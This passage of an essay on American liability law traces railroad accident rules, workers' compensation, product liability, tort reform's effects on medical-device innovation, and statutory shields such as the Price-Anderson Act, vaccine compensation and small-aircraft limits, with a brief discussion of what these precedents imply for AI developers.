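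Fishback and Kantor argue that employers wanted to escape a liability system that had become expensive and unpredictable. In Washington State, judges were mainly responsible for this change. In 1902 the state's supreme court ruled that an employer who broke the law by leaving a machine unguarded could not claim that the worker had accepted the risk. The legislature softened the statute in 1905 to require only "reasonable" safeguards, but that year the court interpreted this to mean every safeguard necessary to prevent accidents. It reasoned that a machine that had caused an accident must have lacked one, which was close to strict liability. The court heard six employers' liability cases in 1904, 35 in 1905 and 53 in 1910. Insurance for a new model plant with every safety device rose from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of payroll.

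Litigation and insurance premiums also rose nationally. State supreme courts decided 154 non-railroad workplace accident cases in 1900 and 490 in 1911. Premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance more than tripled after inflation, partly because employers bought more coverage. After Ohio cut employers' defenses again in 1910, payments to injured married men in the Cleveland area rose about 16 percent, while an Aetna official put the rise in premiums at 100 to 500 percent. An employer facing such increases might well have preferred a higher but predictable bill.

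Fishback and Kantor also found that states tended to adopt the laws earlier if they had strong unions, an organized manufacturing lobby or large, productive manufacturers, or if their liability rules had changed. The labor and employer explanations are therefore compatible. Unions fought for the statutes that raised employers' costs, and the rising costs made employers willing to bargain.

In *The Accidental Republic*, the historian John Fabian Witt gives more weight to ideas. He describes a shift from "free labor", roughly the belief that independent workers make their own bargains, to thinking in terms of insurance and risk. Shaw had reasoned in the older way when he held that Farwell agreed to the danger for $2 a day. Workers' cooperative insurance societies, company relief funds and compulsory compensation were competing experiments, and Witt doubts that compulsory compensation was bound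 to win. White, who points to the many accidents and tiny payments, and Gifford, who points to the spread of factories, make the outcome sound less open.

The New York commission's report is good evidence for Witt's view. It proposed that employers in dangerous trades pay for accidents and recover the cost through the price of their products. As Werner summarized the theory, compensating an injured worker should be as ordinary an expense as repairing a machine. Earl had said nearly the reverse, that neighbors were compensated by the general good. Such ideas explain why states chose a form of insurance instead of only abolishing the three defenses. They explain the timing less well, because Britain had adopted the idea in 1897, and American employers took it up when their liability costs were climbing.

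### Who paid for the new benefits

Workers' compensation paid out much more than the old system. In Wisconsin, benefits rose from about 25 cents per $100 of wages in 1906 to 82 cents in 1913, under the new law. At the Stonega coal company in Virginia, a state with low benefits, spending rose from 97 cents to $1.70 per $100. In Ohio, only 2.9 percent of the families of workers killed in 1915 received nothing. Workers also kept more of the money, because lawyers had often taken 20 to 50 percent of an award under the old system.

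Workers bore part of the cost of workers' compensation through lower pay. In 1911 a Washington employer predicted that firms competing with Oregon and Idaho would have to take a proposed two-cent contribution out of wages. Fishback and Kantor tested this prediction in three dangerous industries. After allowing for prices, skill and other influences, they found that hourly pay fell by 2.2 percent in coal mining and 1.6 percent in lumber when a state adopted the law, but hardly changed in the unionized building trades. For each extra cent of expected benefits, coal miners lost about 1.7 cents in pay, enough to cover the employer's whole insurance cost. Unionized miners seem to have lost much less than nonunion ones, but that result depends on the statistical method.

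These figures support part of Shaw's argument in *Farwell*. If wages fell when employers began paying for accidents, wages had probably included some payment for the danger before. But families also saved $8 to $12 less a year when their expected accident benefits rose by about $7 a year. Fishback and Kantor take this as further evidence that workers had been saving because they could not buy enough accident insurance. A nonunion miner could pay for his entire benefit through lower wages and still be better off, because he was finally insured.

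The change therefore cost employers less than one would infer from the benefit figures. About 90 percent of American workers belonged to no union. If coal and lumber were typical, many of these nonunion workers paid for much of their own compensation, and the main gain was that the loss from an injury no longer fell on one family.

### Why more miners died

Reformers expected employers who paid for accidents to prevent more of them. This seems to have happened on the railroads, where the economist David Buffum found that the federal liability act reduced accident rates. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery, most of them in workplaces, fell under both the liability statutes and workers' compensation. When Buffum reanalyzed Chelius's data with other methods, he found a smaller drop under workers' compensation that could have been due to chance.

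Using data from 23 coal-mining states for 1903 to 1930, Fishback found that miners' death rates were 20 percent higher under statutes limiting employers' defenses and 28 percent higher under workers' compensation. A 20 percent rise meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. Buffum, using a slightly different sample, found death rates 25 percent higher under the statutes and 19 percent higher under workers' compensation.

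This is because both sides can prevent accidents, and a rule that makes one side more careful can make the other less careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Coal loaders were paid by the ton, so time spent propping up the roof reduced their pay. Suppose that skipping props earns a miner an extra $20 a year but adds a one in 200 chance of an injury that costs him $5,000 in wages. The added risk costs him $25 a year on average, so if nobody will compensate him, he sets the props. If workers' compensation covers half his loss, the risk costs him only $12.50, so he gains $7.50 by skipping them.

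The company now pays the other $12.50. It could hire a supervisor for $900 a year to check the props, but he might need a whole day to visit sixty men. That comes to $15 per miner, so the company pays the claims instead. A factory foreman could see sixty workers in two hours, and a guard on a blade protected everyone who used the machine. Factory employers could therefore prevent accidents more cheaply, which may be why their workers did not suffer the same increase.

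This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Better reporting may account for some of the extra deaths. A reviewer quoted by Social History Portal also objects that metal mines must have been just as hard to supervise, yet deaths there declined. Fishback and Kantor insist that the coal miners were not worse off, since they chose to work faster for more money. That is reasonable for the miner's own choice, but his family bore most of the loss if the roof collapsed.

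### Product makers lose their protection

Workers' compensation stopped an injured worker from suing his employer, but generally not the company that had made the machine. At first, the right to sue the manufacturer was of little use. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake 2010) describes a Missouri case that began in 1888, when the cylinder of a new threshing machine broke apart and killed Heizer, who was feeding grain into it. His widow sued the manufacturer. The state's supreme court ruled against her in 1892, because only the farmer who bought the thresher had a contract of sale. The court also declined to apply the exception for dangerous products, because it thought a thresher was more like a handsaw than a poisonous drug.

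New York's highest court abandoned this approach in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use its product, if the product will be dangerous when carelessly made. MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless, and he succeeded because Buick could have found the fault by inspecting the wheel. Other states gradually followed, but in Rabin's account tort law otherwise changed little until about 1960.

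The argument for going beyond negligence came from California. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The state's supreme court upheld her award, holding that the jury could infer from the explosion that the bottler had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court should stop pretending that negligence was the reason. He would have made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products however careful they had been. An injury can ruin the person who suffers it, he argued, while a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. The New York commission had made the same argument for injured workers, and Werner had rejected it.

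Traynor's view became law nineteen years later, in 1963. New Jersey's supreme court had already moved in that direction in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), after the steering failed on a new Plymouth and the buyer's wife was injured. The printed warranty promised only to replace defective parts, but the court refused to enforce that limit and let her sue Chrysler, though she had no contract with anyone. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit a man in the head. Traynor, now writing for the whole California court, held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and professors, soon recommended a similar rule, and many states adopted it, including Missouri in 1969, 77 years after the thresher case.

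In *Henningsen*, as in the earlier decisions about workers' contracts, judges refused to let people sign away claims for injuries that had not happened yet. Legislatures then set a limited payment for workers to replace the agreements judges had rejected. Nobody set one for consumers, so manufacturers faced full damages, including damages for pain.

Drake calls the change a revolution from above, led by law professors and by judges who had studied under Progressive teachers in the 1920s. There was no equivalent of the bargaining between unions and manufacturers. Gifford attributes the change to technology. Neither explanation is enough by itself. Courts found the old contract rule hard to defend by 1916 partly because manufacturers were selling dangerous machines through dealers to people they would never meet. But technology can't fully explain the second step, in 1960, because cars had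 been common for decades by then.

### Strict liability or stronger negligence?

Two law professors disagreed about what the courts had done. George Priest argued in 1985 that judges had accepted "enterprise liability", the idea that a business should pay for the injuries it causes because it can spread the cost. He traced it to the scholars Fritz Kessler and Fleming James, and thought it had led courts after 1960 to what he called absolute liability.

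Schwartz thought Priest had misread the cases, much as he thought Horwitz had misread the earlier ones. He thought the main change after 1960 was the growth of negligence, as courts removed old limits on it. Two decisions by California's supreme court expanded liability this way while still requiring fault. In 1968 the court required landowners to take reasonable care toward everyone on their land, even guests and trespassers. In 1976 it held that a therapist who learned of a patient's plan to kill someone could have a duty to warn the intended victim.

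Schwartz said much the same of product liability, though how strict it is depends on the kind of defect. If a saw leaves the factory with a cracked blade that careful inspection would have missed, the maker still pays, which is strict liability. If every saw of that model lacks a guard, a court usually has to ask whether a guard would have prevented enough injuries to justify its cost before it can decide whether the design is defective. This is the same question as whether to fit a spark arrester in the wheat-field example, and it is in substance a negligence test. Courts treat missing warnings in a similar way.

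Schwartz has the stronger argument on designs and warnings, where one ruling can condemn a whole product line. The American Law Institute came close to his position in 1998, when it kept strict liability for manufacturing flaws but generally required proof of a reasonable alternative design in design cases. Rabin adds that "absolute" was the wrong word, since even under strict liability the victim must prove everything except carelessness. But Priest was right that judges had started to talk about manufacturers as insurers. Dropping the contract requirement also exposed companies to claims they had never faced under any standard of care.

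### Legislatures push back

Small manufacturers of industrial machinery were among the first to complain, asking Congress in the mid-1970s for relief from lawsuits and rising insurance premiums. Drake finds that they got little. Congress worried about interfering with state law, including workers' compensation, and in the early 1980s it only let manufacturers pool their risks.

State legislatures did more. When liability insurance became expensive or unobtainable for many businesses in the mid-1980s, most legislatures responded by capping damages for pain and suffering, restricting punitive damages, or limiting the rule that let a victim collect the whole award from any one of several wrongdoers. Schwartz dated the leveling off of the courts' expansion of liability to the same years.

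Scholars disagree about how much the statutes achieved. Schuck (1988), in *In the Public Interest*, thought that legislatures had seldom managed to curb liability, because courts usually had the final say and usually favored compensation. Many of the new laws were then only two or three years old. Drake (2013), in *Tort Reform and American Political Economy*, concludes that the reaction was forceful enough to defeat the larger aims of the judges and professors, though their changes to liability lasted. The statutes fit Drake's conclusion, since they mostly reduced what a winning plaintiff could collect and did not restore the rule that had defeated Heizer's widow. Congress passed a national product liability bill in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it, which left the subject mainly to the states.

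## Did lighter liability speed up growth or invention?

Supporters of the state limits on liability argued that lawsuits were holding American industry back. Galasso and Luo quote the business scholar Michael Porter, who wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation." The subsidy thesis rests on a similar assumption about the nineteenth century, since lenient rules could finance growth only if they saved industry a significant amount of money. Economists have measured liability's effect on invention only with data from the 1980s onward, and the evidence for the railroads is indirect.

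### Why lobby a judge?

Horwitz thought businesses liked help from courts because nobody noticed it. Richard Epstein answered in *The Social Consequences of Common Law Rules* (1982) that courts were a poor place to seek favors. A common-law rule is general, so it helps and hurts people on both sides of an industry. The negligence rule that protects a railroad from a farmer's suit also protects a farmer whose cow derails a train. Some suits, such as *Rylands*, also set one business against another. Epstein expected interest groups to focus on legislatures, because legislators can choose which companies gain and how much, while judges can't.

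His argument is convincing for the negligence rule but much less so for the fellow-servant rule, which helped only employers. Railroads were also the defendants in most injury suits, so even a general rule could favor them in practice. A railroad might well prefer a statute, but it had no reason to turn down a favorable ruling.

### Land for the railroads

Legislatures helped railroads openly. Congress gave them about 131 million acres of federal land, mostly between 1850 and 1871. States and towns had started helping them earlier. Michael Martorelli estimates in *Financial History* that the federal government provided only 10 to 15 percent of spending on the transportation network before the Civil War, and that state and local governments and private investors provided the rest.

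This counts against Horwitz's claim that open aid was too conspicuous to be practical. He could reply that open aid did cause trouble, since several states defaulted on canal and railroad debts in the early 1840s and many then restricted such aid in their constitutions. But Congress made its largest gifts after that.

The value of the railroad land grants is disputed. The government sold other public land for slightly less than $1 an acre on average, which would make the grants worth about $130 million. That estimate excludes any value the land gained once trains reached it. In return, according to *Land Grants for Railroads and Internal Improvements*, railroads that had received land carried government traffic at half the normal rate and mail at 80 percent of it. Railroads without grants often matched the lower rates to win the business. When the industry campaigned to end these discounts,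 it argued that the land had never been worth much, and its figures differed widely from those of the federal official who studied the question.

Congress gave railroads some sections of land along their lines and kept others, which it priced at $2.50 an acre. It expected the railroad to make the remaining land so much easier to sell that the government would collect as much as it would have for all the land. In the wheat-field example, a $25 levy on landowners kept the train running under strict liability. The railroad would need no levy if it owned land that gained $25 in value with each run. A land grant could therefore reward a railroad for its external benefits without making the farmers pay. But Congress had no federal land to give in New York, where *Ryan* and *Losee* arose.

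The savings from lenient accident law are harder to total. An early twentieth-century accounting table in *Classification Of Operating Expenses* lists $1.37 million for "injuries to persons", or 0.077 percent of railroad operating expenses, but this entry covers only the maintenance of equipment. Even a complete total of injury expenses would not measure the subsidy, which would be the harm that railroads did not pay for.

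By a rough calculation, unpaid accidents may eventually have been worth as much to the railroads as the land. At $6,000 in lost earnings per death, the figure used earlier for a worker's family, about 21,700 uncompensated deaths would equal the land's $130 million. Railroads in Allegheny County alone killed 125 workers in one year, so by 1900 the national industry could plausibly have reached 21,700 deaths within a decade or two. Higher wages for dangerous work would reduce the subsidy.

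Lighter liability was worth much less to railroads when the industry was young. The country had about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 and 193,000 in 1900, so most of the accidents happened long after Shaw had written his opinions. A company also had to build a line before it could save money on accidents there. Land, however, could pay for construction. The Santa Fe railroad bought 340,180 acres of a Potawatomi reserve at a modest price, quickly resold it, and used the money to start building.

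Iowa and Georgia abolished the fellow-servant rule for railroads early, so they provide a crude test of whether heavier liability slowed construction. Iowa's track grew from 655 miles in 1860, two years before it abolished the rule, to 2,683 in 1870, while the national total rose by less than three-quarters. Georgia's grew from 643 miles to 1,420 during the 1850s, the decade in which it abolished the rule, while the national total more than tripled. Settlement, war and land grants affected these figures far more than tort law did. Still, companies evidently kept building in states where workers could sue them for injuries caused by a coworker's negligence.

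### Do companies respond to liability at all?

Lighter liability can change an industry only if the industry responds to liability. Critics of the economic theory of torts had long doubted that the threat of a lawsuit made anyone more careful, because insurers pay many of the judgments, people often cause accidents through a moment's inattention, and few know the legal rules. Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, reviewed the evidence on workplaces, roads, hospitals and products. He rejected the strong claim that tort law deters carelessness as thoroughly as economic models predict, because careless driving, medicine and manufacturing were still common. But he accepted the moderate claim that it prevents a significant amount of harm.

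According to one study he cites, the Federal Employers' Liability Act saved as many as 32,000 railroad workers over 72 years. Another estimates that malpractice liability reduced the number of patients negligently injured in New York hospitals by about 30 percent. After Quebec replaced lawsuits over car injuries with guaranteed compensation, fatal accidents rose by 7 percent in one estimate and about 10 percent in another, though changes in insurance pricing seem to have caused much of the increase.

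Schwartz also thought that some people respond to liability rules more than others. A farmer who stacks crops beside a railroad makes the same decision repeatedly and can expect a fire sooner or later, so a liability rule may well change what he does. A pedestrian who carelessly crosses the track once is unlikely to be thinking about tort law. Companies designing products are more like the farmer, because they make deliberate choices and large ones can study their legal risks.

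In the late 1980s the Conference Board, a business research group, asked 2,000 chief executives how product liability had affected their companies. Only about 270 answered. Of these, 35 percent had made products safer because of claims they had faced, and 33 percent had redesigned products. But 36 percent had dropped product lines, and 30 percent had decided not to introduce new products.

The Conference Board counted the dropped products as damage. Schwartz found this odd, since product liability is supposed to keep excessively dangerous products off the market. He gives examples on both sides. The public probably lost out when Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, disappeared. Its maker had won almost every case but could not justify the cost of defending the drug. Monsanto abandoned a substitute for asbestos and blamed product liability, but the Environmental Protection Agency had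 identified the substitute as a possible carcinogen.

### When liability pays for invention

The survey suggests why the overall effect on invention could go either way. A company worried about lawsuits may drop a dangerous product or invent a safer one. Galasso and Luo put this into a short model that extends their profit formula, *b − rH* (profit before liability, less the chance of an injury times its liability cost). If *N* is a new technology and *O* the old one, the company's best level of research effort is

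*x\* = b<sub>N</sub> − b<sub>O</sub> + (r<sub>O</sub> − r<sub>N</sub>)H*

The company works harder on a new technology the more it adds to profit after liability. A higher *H* therefore increases research on technologies safer than the old one and reduces research on riskier ones. Suppose a company that makes saws is considering two new designs:

| Design | Profit before liability | Chance of injury | Profit if an injury costs $100 | Profit if an injury costs $50 |
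|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current saw | $50 | 10% | $40 | $45 |
| Safer saw | $52 | 4% | $48 | $50 |
| Riskier saw | $60 | 16% | $44 | $52 |

When an injury costs the company $100, the safer saw adds $8 to its profit and the riskier one adds $4. If an injury costs half as much, the safer saw adds $5 and the riskier one $7. The company is as inventive as before, but it now has more reason to invent the riskier saw. If liability rose to $1,400 an injury, the company would lose money even with the safer saw and would do better to leave the business.

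Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found a similar pattern among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They compared companies' expected liability costs with their research intensity, meaning research spending relative to company size. Research intensity rose with liability costs at low and moderate levels but fell at very high levels. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15 percent. Liability mainly affected product research, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

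The weakness of this evidence is that it compares different companies. A manufacturer that does a lot of research may sell more unfamiliar products, which may cost more to insure. Research would then be raising liability costs as well as being affected by them.

### Damages caps and medical devices

State tort reforms provide a better test because researchers can see what happens when a legislature changes liability. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied caps on damages for pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005. They used inventors' addresses to count medical-instrument patents in each state. In states with a cap, patenting was about 14 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

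The caps mainly protected doctors, who buy medical devices, and had little effect on manufacturers' liability. A doctor who fears a malpractice suit will pay for a monitor that catches trouble early or a tool that makes a difficult delivery safer. When a cap makes suits less expensive, doctors have less reason to buy such devices, and inventors have less reason to develop them. A cap could also encourage doctors to try risky but promising devices, though this effect was smaller on average.

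Several details support this explanation. The decline was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopedics, where patients often sue, and negligible in fields such as dentistry, where they seldom do. It appeared mostly after five years, a plausible delay for research. Patents for measuring and testing instruments outside medicine did not decline similarly, so the states with caps were not becoming less inventive overall. Most of the effect was local, partly because practicing doctors invent many devices themselves.

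The 14 percent figure may overstate the loss. Galasso and Luo used later citations to judge each patent's value and found no clear effect on the top or bottom fifth. The missing inventions were in the middle, and some of them might have done more to protect doctors from lawsuits than to help patients.

### The supplier that won every case

In another part of the same industry, liability badly damaged invention. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed and patients sued. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. DuPont won all the lawsuits, but defending against them took ten years and cost more than $40 million. It had earned only a few thousand dollars from selling the polymer for these implants.

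Other suppliers saw what had happened and stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Suits over silicone breast implants increased their alarm. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures could have discouraged inventors. Patenting of the remaining implants fell 36 percent relative to non-implant devices after 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

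Implant patenting held up better at foreign companies, which had better access to foreign polymers, than at American ones. A loss of confidence in implants among American patients would have hurt foreign manufacturers too. Research on the polymers themselves did not decline, even at DuPont, because the implant market that suppliers gave up was such a small part of their business.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. It did not rise above its normal level, which suggests that companies had abandoned some inventions rather than postponed them. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused.

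DuPont never had to pay a judgment, but it did have to pay to defend itself, so a damages cap would have saved it little. It needed a quick way to get dismissed from cases in which it had done nothing wrong, which would have helped it without taking away any claim the patients could have won. The patients' main difficulty was that Vitek could not pay a judgment.

### Seven years in court

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied manufacturers that faced lawsuits themselves. The study, published in a journal in 2026, covers 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. During a large group of suits over a type of device, the companies being sued were about 40 percent less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device of that type. The suits lasted about seven years on average. Competitors selling the same type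 of device also slowed down, but less.

A company that knows its product is hurting people may delay replacing it because plaintiffs could use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Lawsuits also take up money and the attention of the people who would develop the replacement.

The slowdown did not extend to other types of device, even those with closely related technology, and applications for the affected type recovered soon after the suits ended. The companies filed as many patents as before. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries.

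Serious failures could cause both lawsuits and a shortage of new products, which would make the lawsuits look more harmful than they were. To address this, Galasso and Luo used two government decisions that changed the number of suits. For twenty years the FDA kept many injury reports for about 100 types of device in a non-public database, and lawyers brought fewer cases where such information was missing. In 2008, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, and suits over those devices declined. Both comparisons confirmed that litigation reduces new product introductions. But reducing litigation by keeping injuries secret also keeps that information from doctors and patients.

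### From implants to AI models

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the implant suppliers' problem could recur. Frontier developers sell general-purpose models to many industries, and some of their customers are start-ups that could not pay for a serious accident. If a medical start-up went bankrupt after its AI system injured patients, the patients might sue the model's developer. A developer that earned little from medicine might then refuse to sell to medical companies.

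The comparison is limited, though, because DuPont sold a raw material and had no part in designing the jaw implant. A frontier developer trains the model and influences how it behaves in customers' products, so the developer can prevent some accidents that DuPont could not. An exemption for suppliers who stay out of design would not obviously fit a company that designs the most important component.

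The damages-cap study concerns the liability of users, so it has a different implication. If hospitals must pay for mistakes they make with AI, they have a reason to pay more for a reliable model, and developers have a reason to build one. Protecting hospitals from those claims could reduce demand for reliable models. This incentive depends on customers being able to tell which models are safer. It is also weaker for harm to third parties, since a customer that isn't liable to them has little financial reason to pay for their safety.

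The specific percentages do not apply to AI. Patents and FDA applications are reasonable measures of invention in medical devices, but an AI developer can improve a model without filing either. Device makers also face FDA review, so these studies measure how liability affects companies that a regulator already supervises. The injuries, though severe, happen to one patient at a time, and none of the studies includes an accident large enough to bankrupt a major manufacturer in a day.

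In the model of research effort, very profitable technologies should be the least sensitive to liability. If a new product is expected to earn far more than the old one, a moderate change in expected damages won't alter the decision to develop it. The lack of a clear effect on the most valuable patents fits this prediction. A developer that expects enormous profits from its next AI model would probably build it under a lenient or a moderately strict rule, but the rule could still affect how much the developer spends on making the model safe.

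Speed may matter more in AI than in the industries these studies examined. Damages caps took about five years to affect device patenting, while AI developers replace their models within months. If suits over an AI model took seven years, as the device suits did, the developer would have released many successors before the court decided whether the original was defective.

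## What happened when Congress shielded industries by statute?

Epstein thought that an industry seeking relief from lawsuits would do better to ask a legislature than a court, and many industries have done so since the 1950s. *Removing Torts* (Grey 2025) lists federal statutes that protect gun makers, social media platforms and, for the September 11, 2001 attacks, airlines. A shield for AI developers would probably also come from a legislature, so these statutes are closer precedents than the judicial opinions of Shaw and Earl.

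### Nuclear power

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, but the companies hesitated. A catastrophic accident was unlikely, but it could do far more damage than insurers would cover, which was $60 million at most. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and equipment makers told Congress they would not take part unless it limited their liability.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the nuclear industry's total liability for one accident to $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million. The protection covers every company that might be liable, including designers and suppliers of parts (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*, draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission). A supplier in DuPont's position would not have to fear that victims would sue it as the last solvent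 defendant.

In many states, victims at first had to prove negligence. Congress changed that in 1966 for serious releases of radiation. Companies now have to waive most defenses, so a claimant needs to prove only the injury, its cost, and that the radiation caused it. Proving the cause can still be hard, since a cancer may appear decades later. The 1966 rule also let companies reject claims filed more than ten years after an accident. Congress extended that limit to twenty years in 1975 and removed the limit in 1988, leaving victims three years from when they should have known of the injury and its cause.

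In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money with the industry's. After an accident at any plant, every owner of a large reactor would owe up to $5 million per reactor for damage beyond the insurance. By 1978 reactor owners would have supplied $315 million of the $560 million available after an accident, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. The government's share reached zero in November 1982, when the eightieth large reactor received its license.

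Taxpayers fared better than potential victims under the Price-Anderson Act. Its limit on liability for a nuclear accident stayed at $560 million for 25 years, and inflation cut the limit's value in 2019 dollars from about $5 billion to $1.48 billion.

The limit has since grown with the pool. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site carries $500 million of insurance, and each of 95 reactors would contribute up to about $158 million after an accident. The total is $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI developers.

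### The neighbors' lawsuit

In 1973 an environmental group, a union and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas asked a federal court to strike down the act. The trial judge did, finding that the act's liability limit bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return. He also objected that it made the people injured in an accident bear the cost of electricity that benefited everyone, the same complaint the farmers make in the wheat-field example.

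The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the trial judge's view on every point in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger took the industry's testimony as evidence that Congress needed a limit on liability to get plants built. He admitted that any figure would be arbitrary, but he thought an accident above the limit was extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised in 1975 to take whatever action was necessary if one happened. He didn't think the limit would encourage carelessness, because regulators still controlled safety and the utility would suffer "perhaps the largest damages" in an accident. He also thought a guaranteed fund that paid victims without proof of fault was a fair substitute for suing a company that might run out of money.

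His last point is the strongest. A right to sue for $10 billion is worth little against a company with $2 billion.

Burger's point about carelessness was tested nine months later, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid $42 million in claims and $29 million in expenses, while the cleanup cost about $973 million. As Burger had expected, the damage to the plant cost far more than the claims, but the prospect of that loss had not prevented the accident. A company also can't lose more than it has, so once an accident has bankrupted the owner, further harm to the public costs the owner nothing.

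The system served the public fairly well after Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes insurance adjusters advancing living expenses to families who had evacuated, some of whom returned what they hadn't spent. The much larger 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the act names no source for the money.

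### What is the limit worth?

The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute (2002), argues that the limit on reactor owners' liability is a subsidy even if no accident exceeds it, because the owners save on insurance every year. He compares it to the government paying for his car insurance, which would leave him better off whether or not he crashed.

Estimates of the saving differ widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums owners paid on the risk they still bore to the risk they didn't, and got figures as high as $33 million per reactor per year. Grist reports a federal energy agency's estimate of about $30 million. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected an error in the 1990 study, which cut its figures about tenfold. Heyes now considers both the original and the corrected figures unreliable, because the method assumes that someone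 at an insurance company knows the true odds of a catastrophe, and he doubts that anyone there does.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* gives a much lower estimate, about $600,000 per reactor per year, or less than 1 percent of the cost of new nuclear power. The office based this estimate on government studies of accident risks. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the office's expectation that an accident causing $500 billion in damage would occur three times in 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year. Either other accidents account for the difference or the calculation contains a mistake.

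The subsidy may be small on average, but companies refused to build without it partly because a rare accident could ruin them. A company may be unable to insure against a one-in-a-million catastrophe at any price, and its lenders may not want to bear the risk either. The companies also had an interest in exaggerating their reluctance. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney likewise argued that nobody would invest in nuclear plants unless Congress renewed the act. Heyes replied that this might be true but did not show that the plants were worth building. If the government wants to help the industry, he would rather it paid cash, which would not weaken the incentive to operate safely.

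### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s lawsuits nearly ended American production of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which many parents blamed for their children's disabilities. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), plaintiffs brought nine suits against the vaccine's makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, there were shortages of the vaccine.

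The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. Families file a petition against the government instead of suing the manufacturer. An official table lists recognized injuries and how soon after vaccination they should appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the family wins unless the government proves that something else caused it. The fund pays for medical care, special education, lost earnings and pain, with $250,000 for a death. It also covers lawyers' fees, even for reasonable claims that fail. In exchange, manufacturers are not liable for unavoidable side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings.

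Families who reject the result can still sue, but the Supreme Court has left them few grounds for doing so. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a vaccination in 1992, when she was six months old. Her parents filed a petition in 1995 and lost in 2002, although the act generally allows only 240 days for the first decision. They then sued over the vaccine's design. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that the act bars all claims over a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the act protected a manufacturer only if no feasible design would have avoided the injury.

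HRSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the program, counts 13,310 successful petitions and 13,360 dismissals since 1988. It puts the fund's total compensation at about $5.6 billion, or roughly $420,000 per successful petition. Claimants have succeeded more often recently. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, gives a success rate of about 85 percent for cases decided between June 2024 and November 2025. Adults filed 94 percent of the new petitions in that period, although Congress created the program for children.

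### Small aircraft

Small planes can fly for decades, so their makers faced lawsuits over aircraft they had built a generation earlier. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed product liability. But fuel had also become expensive, and older planes still in use competed with new ones.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most suits against the manufacturer once a small plane is 18 years old, though each replacement part starts its own 18-year period. People on the ground can still sue, and so can others if the manufacturer hid a known defect from regulators. The act created no compensation fund. If a defect in a 20-year-old plane kills the pilot, the family may have a claim against a careless mechanic but usually has none against the manufacturer.

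Cessna resumed production in 1996, and the industry's shipments roughly tripled between 1994 and 2000. Shipments were still far below the 1978 level, which suggests that lawsuits were only part of the problem. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that planes had fewer accidents after passing the 18-year mark, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Coal miners, by contrast, had responded to compensation by taking less care.

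### Online services

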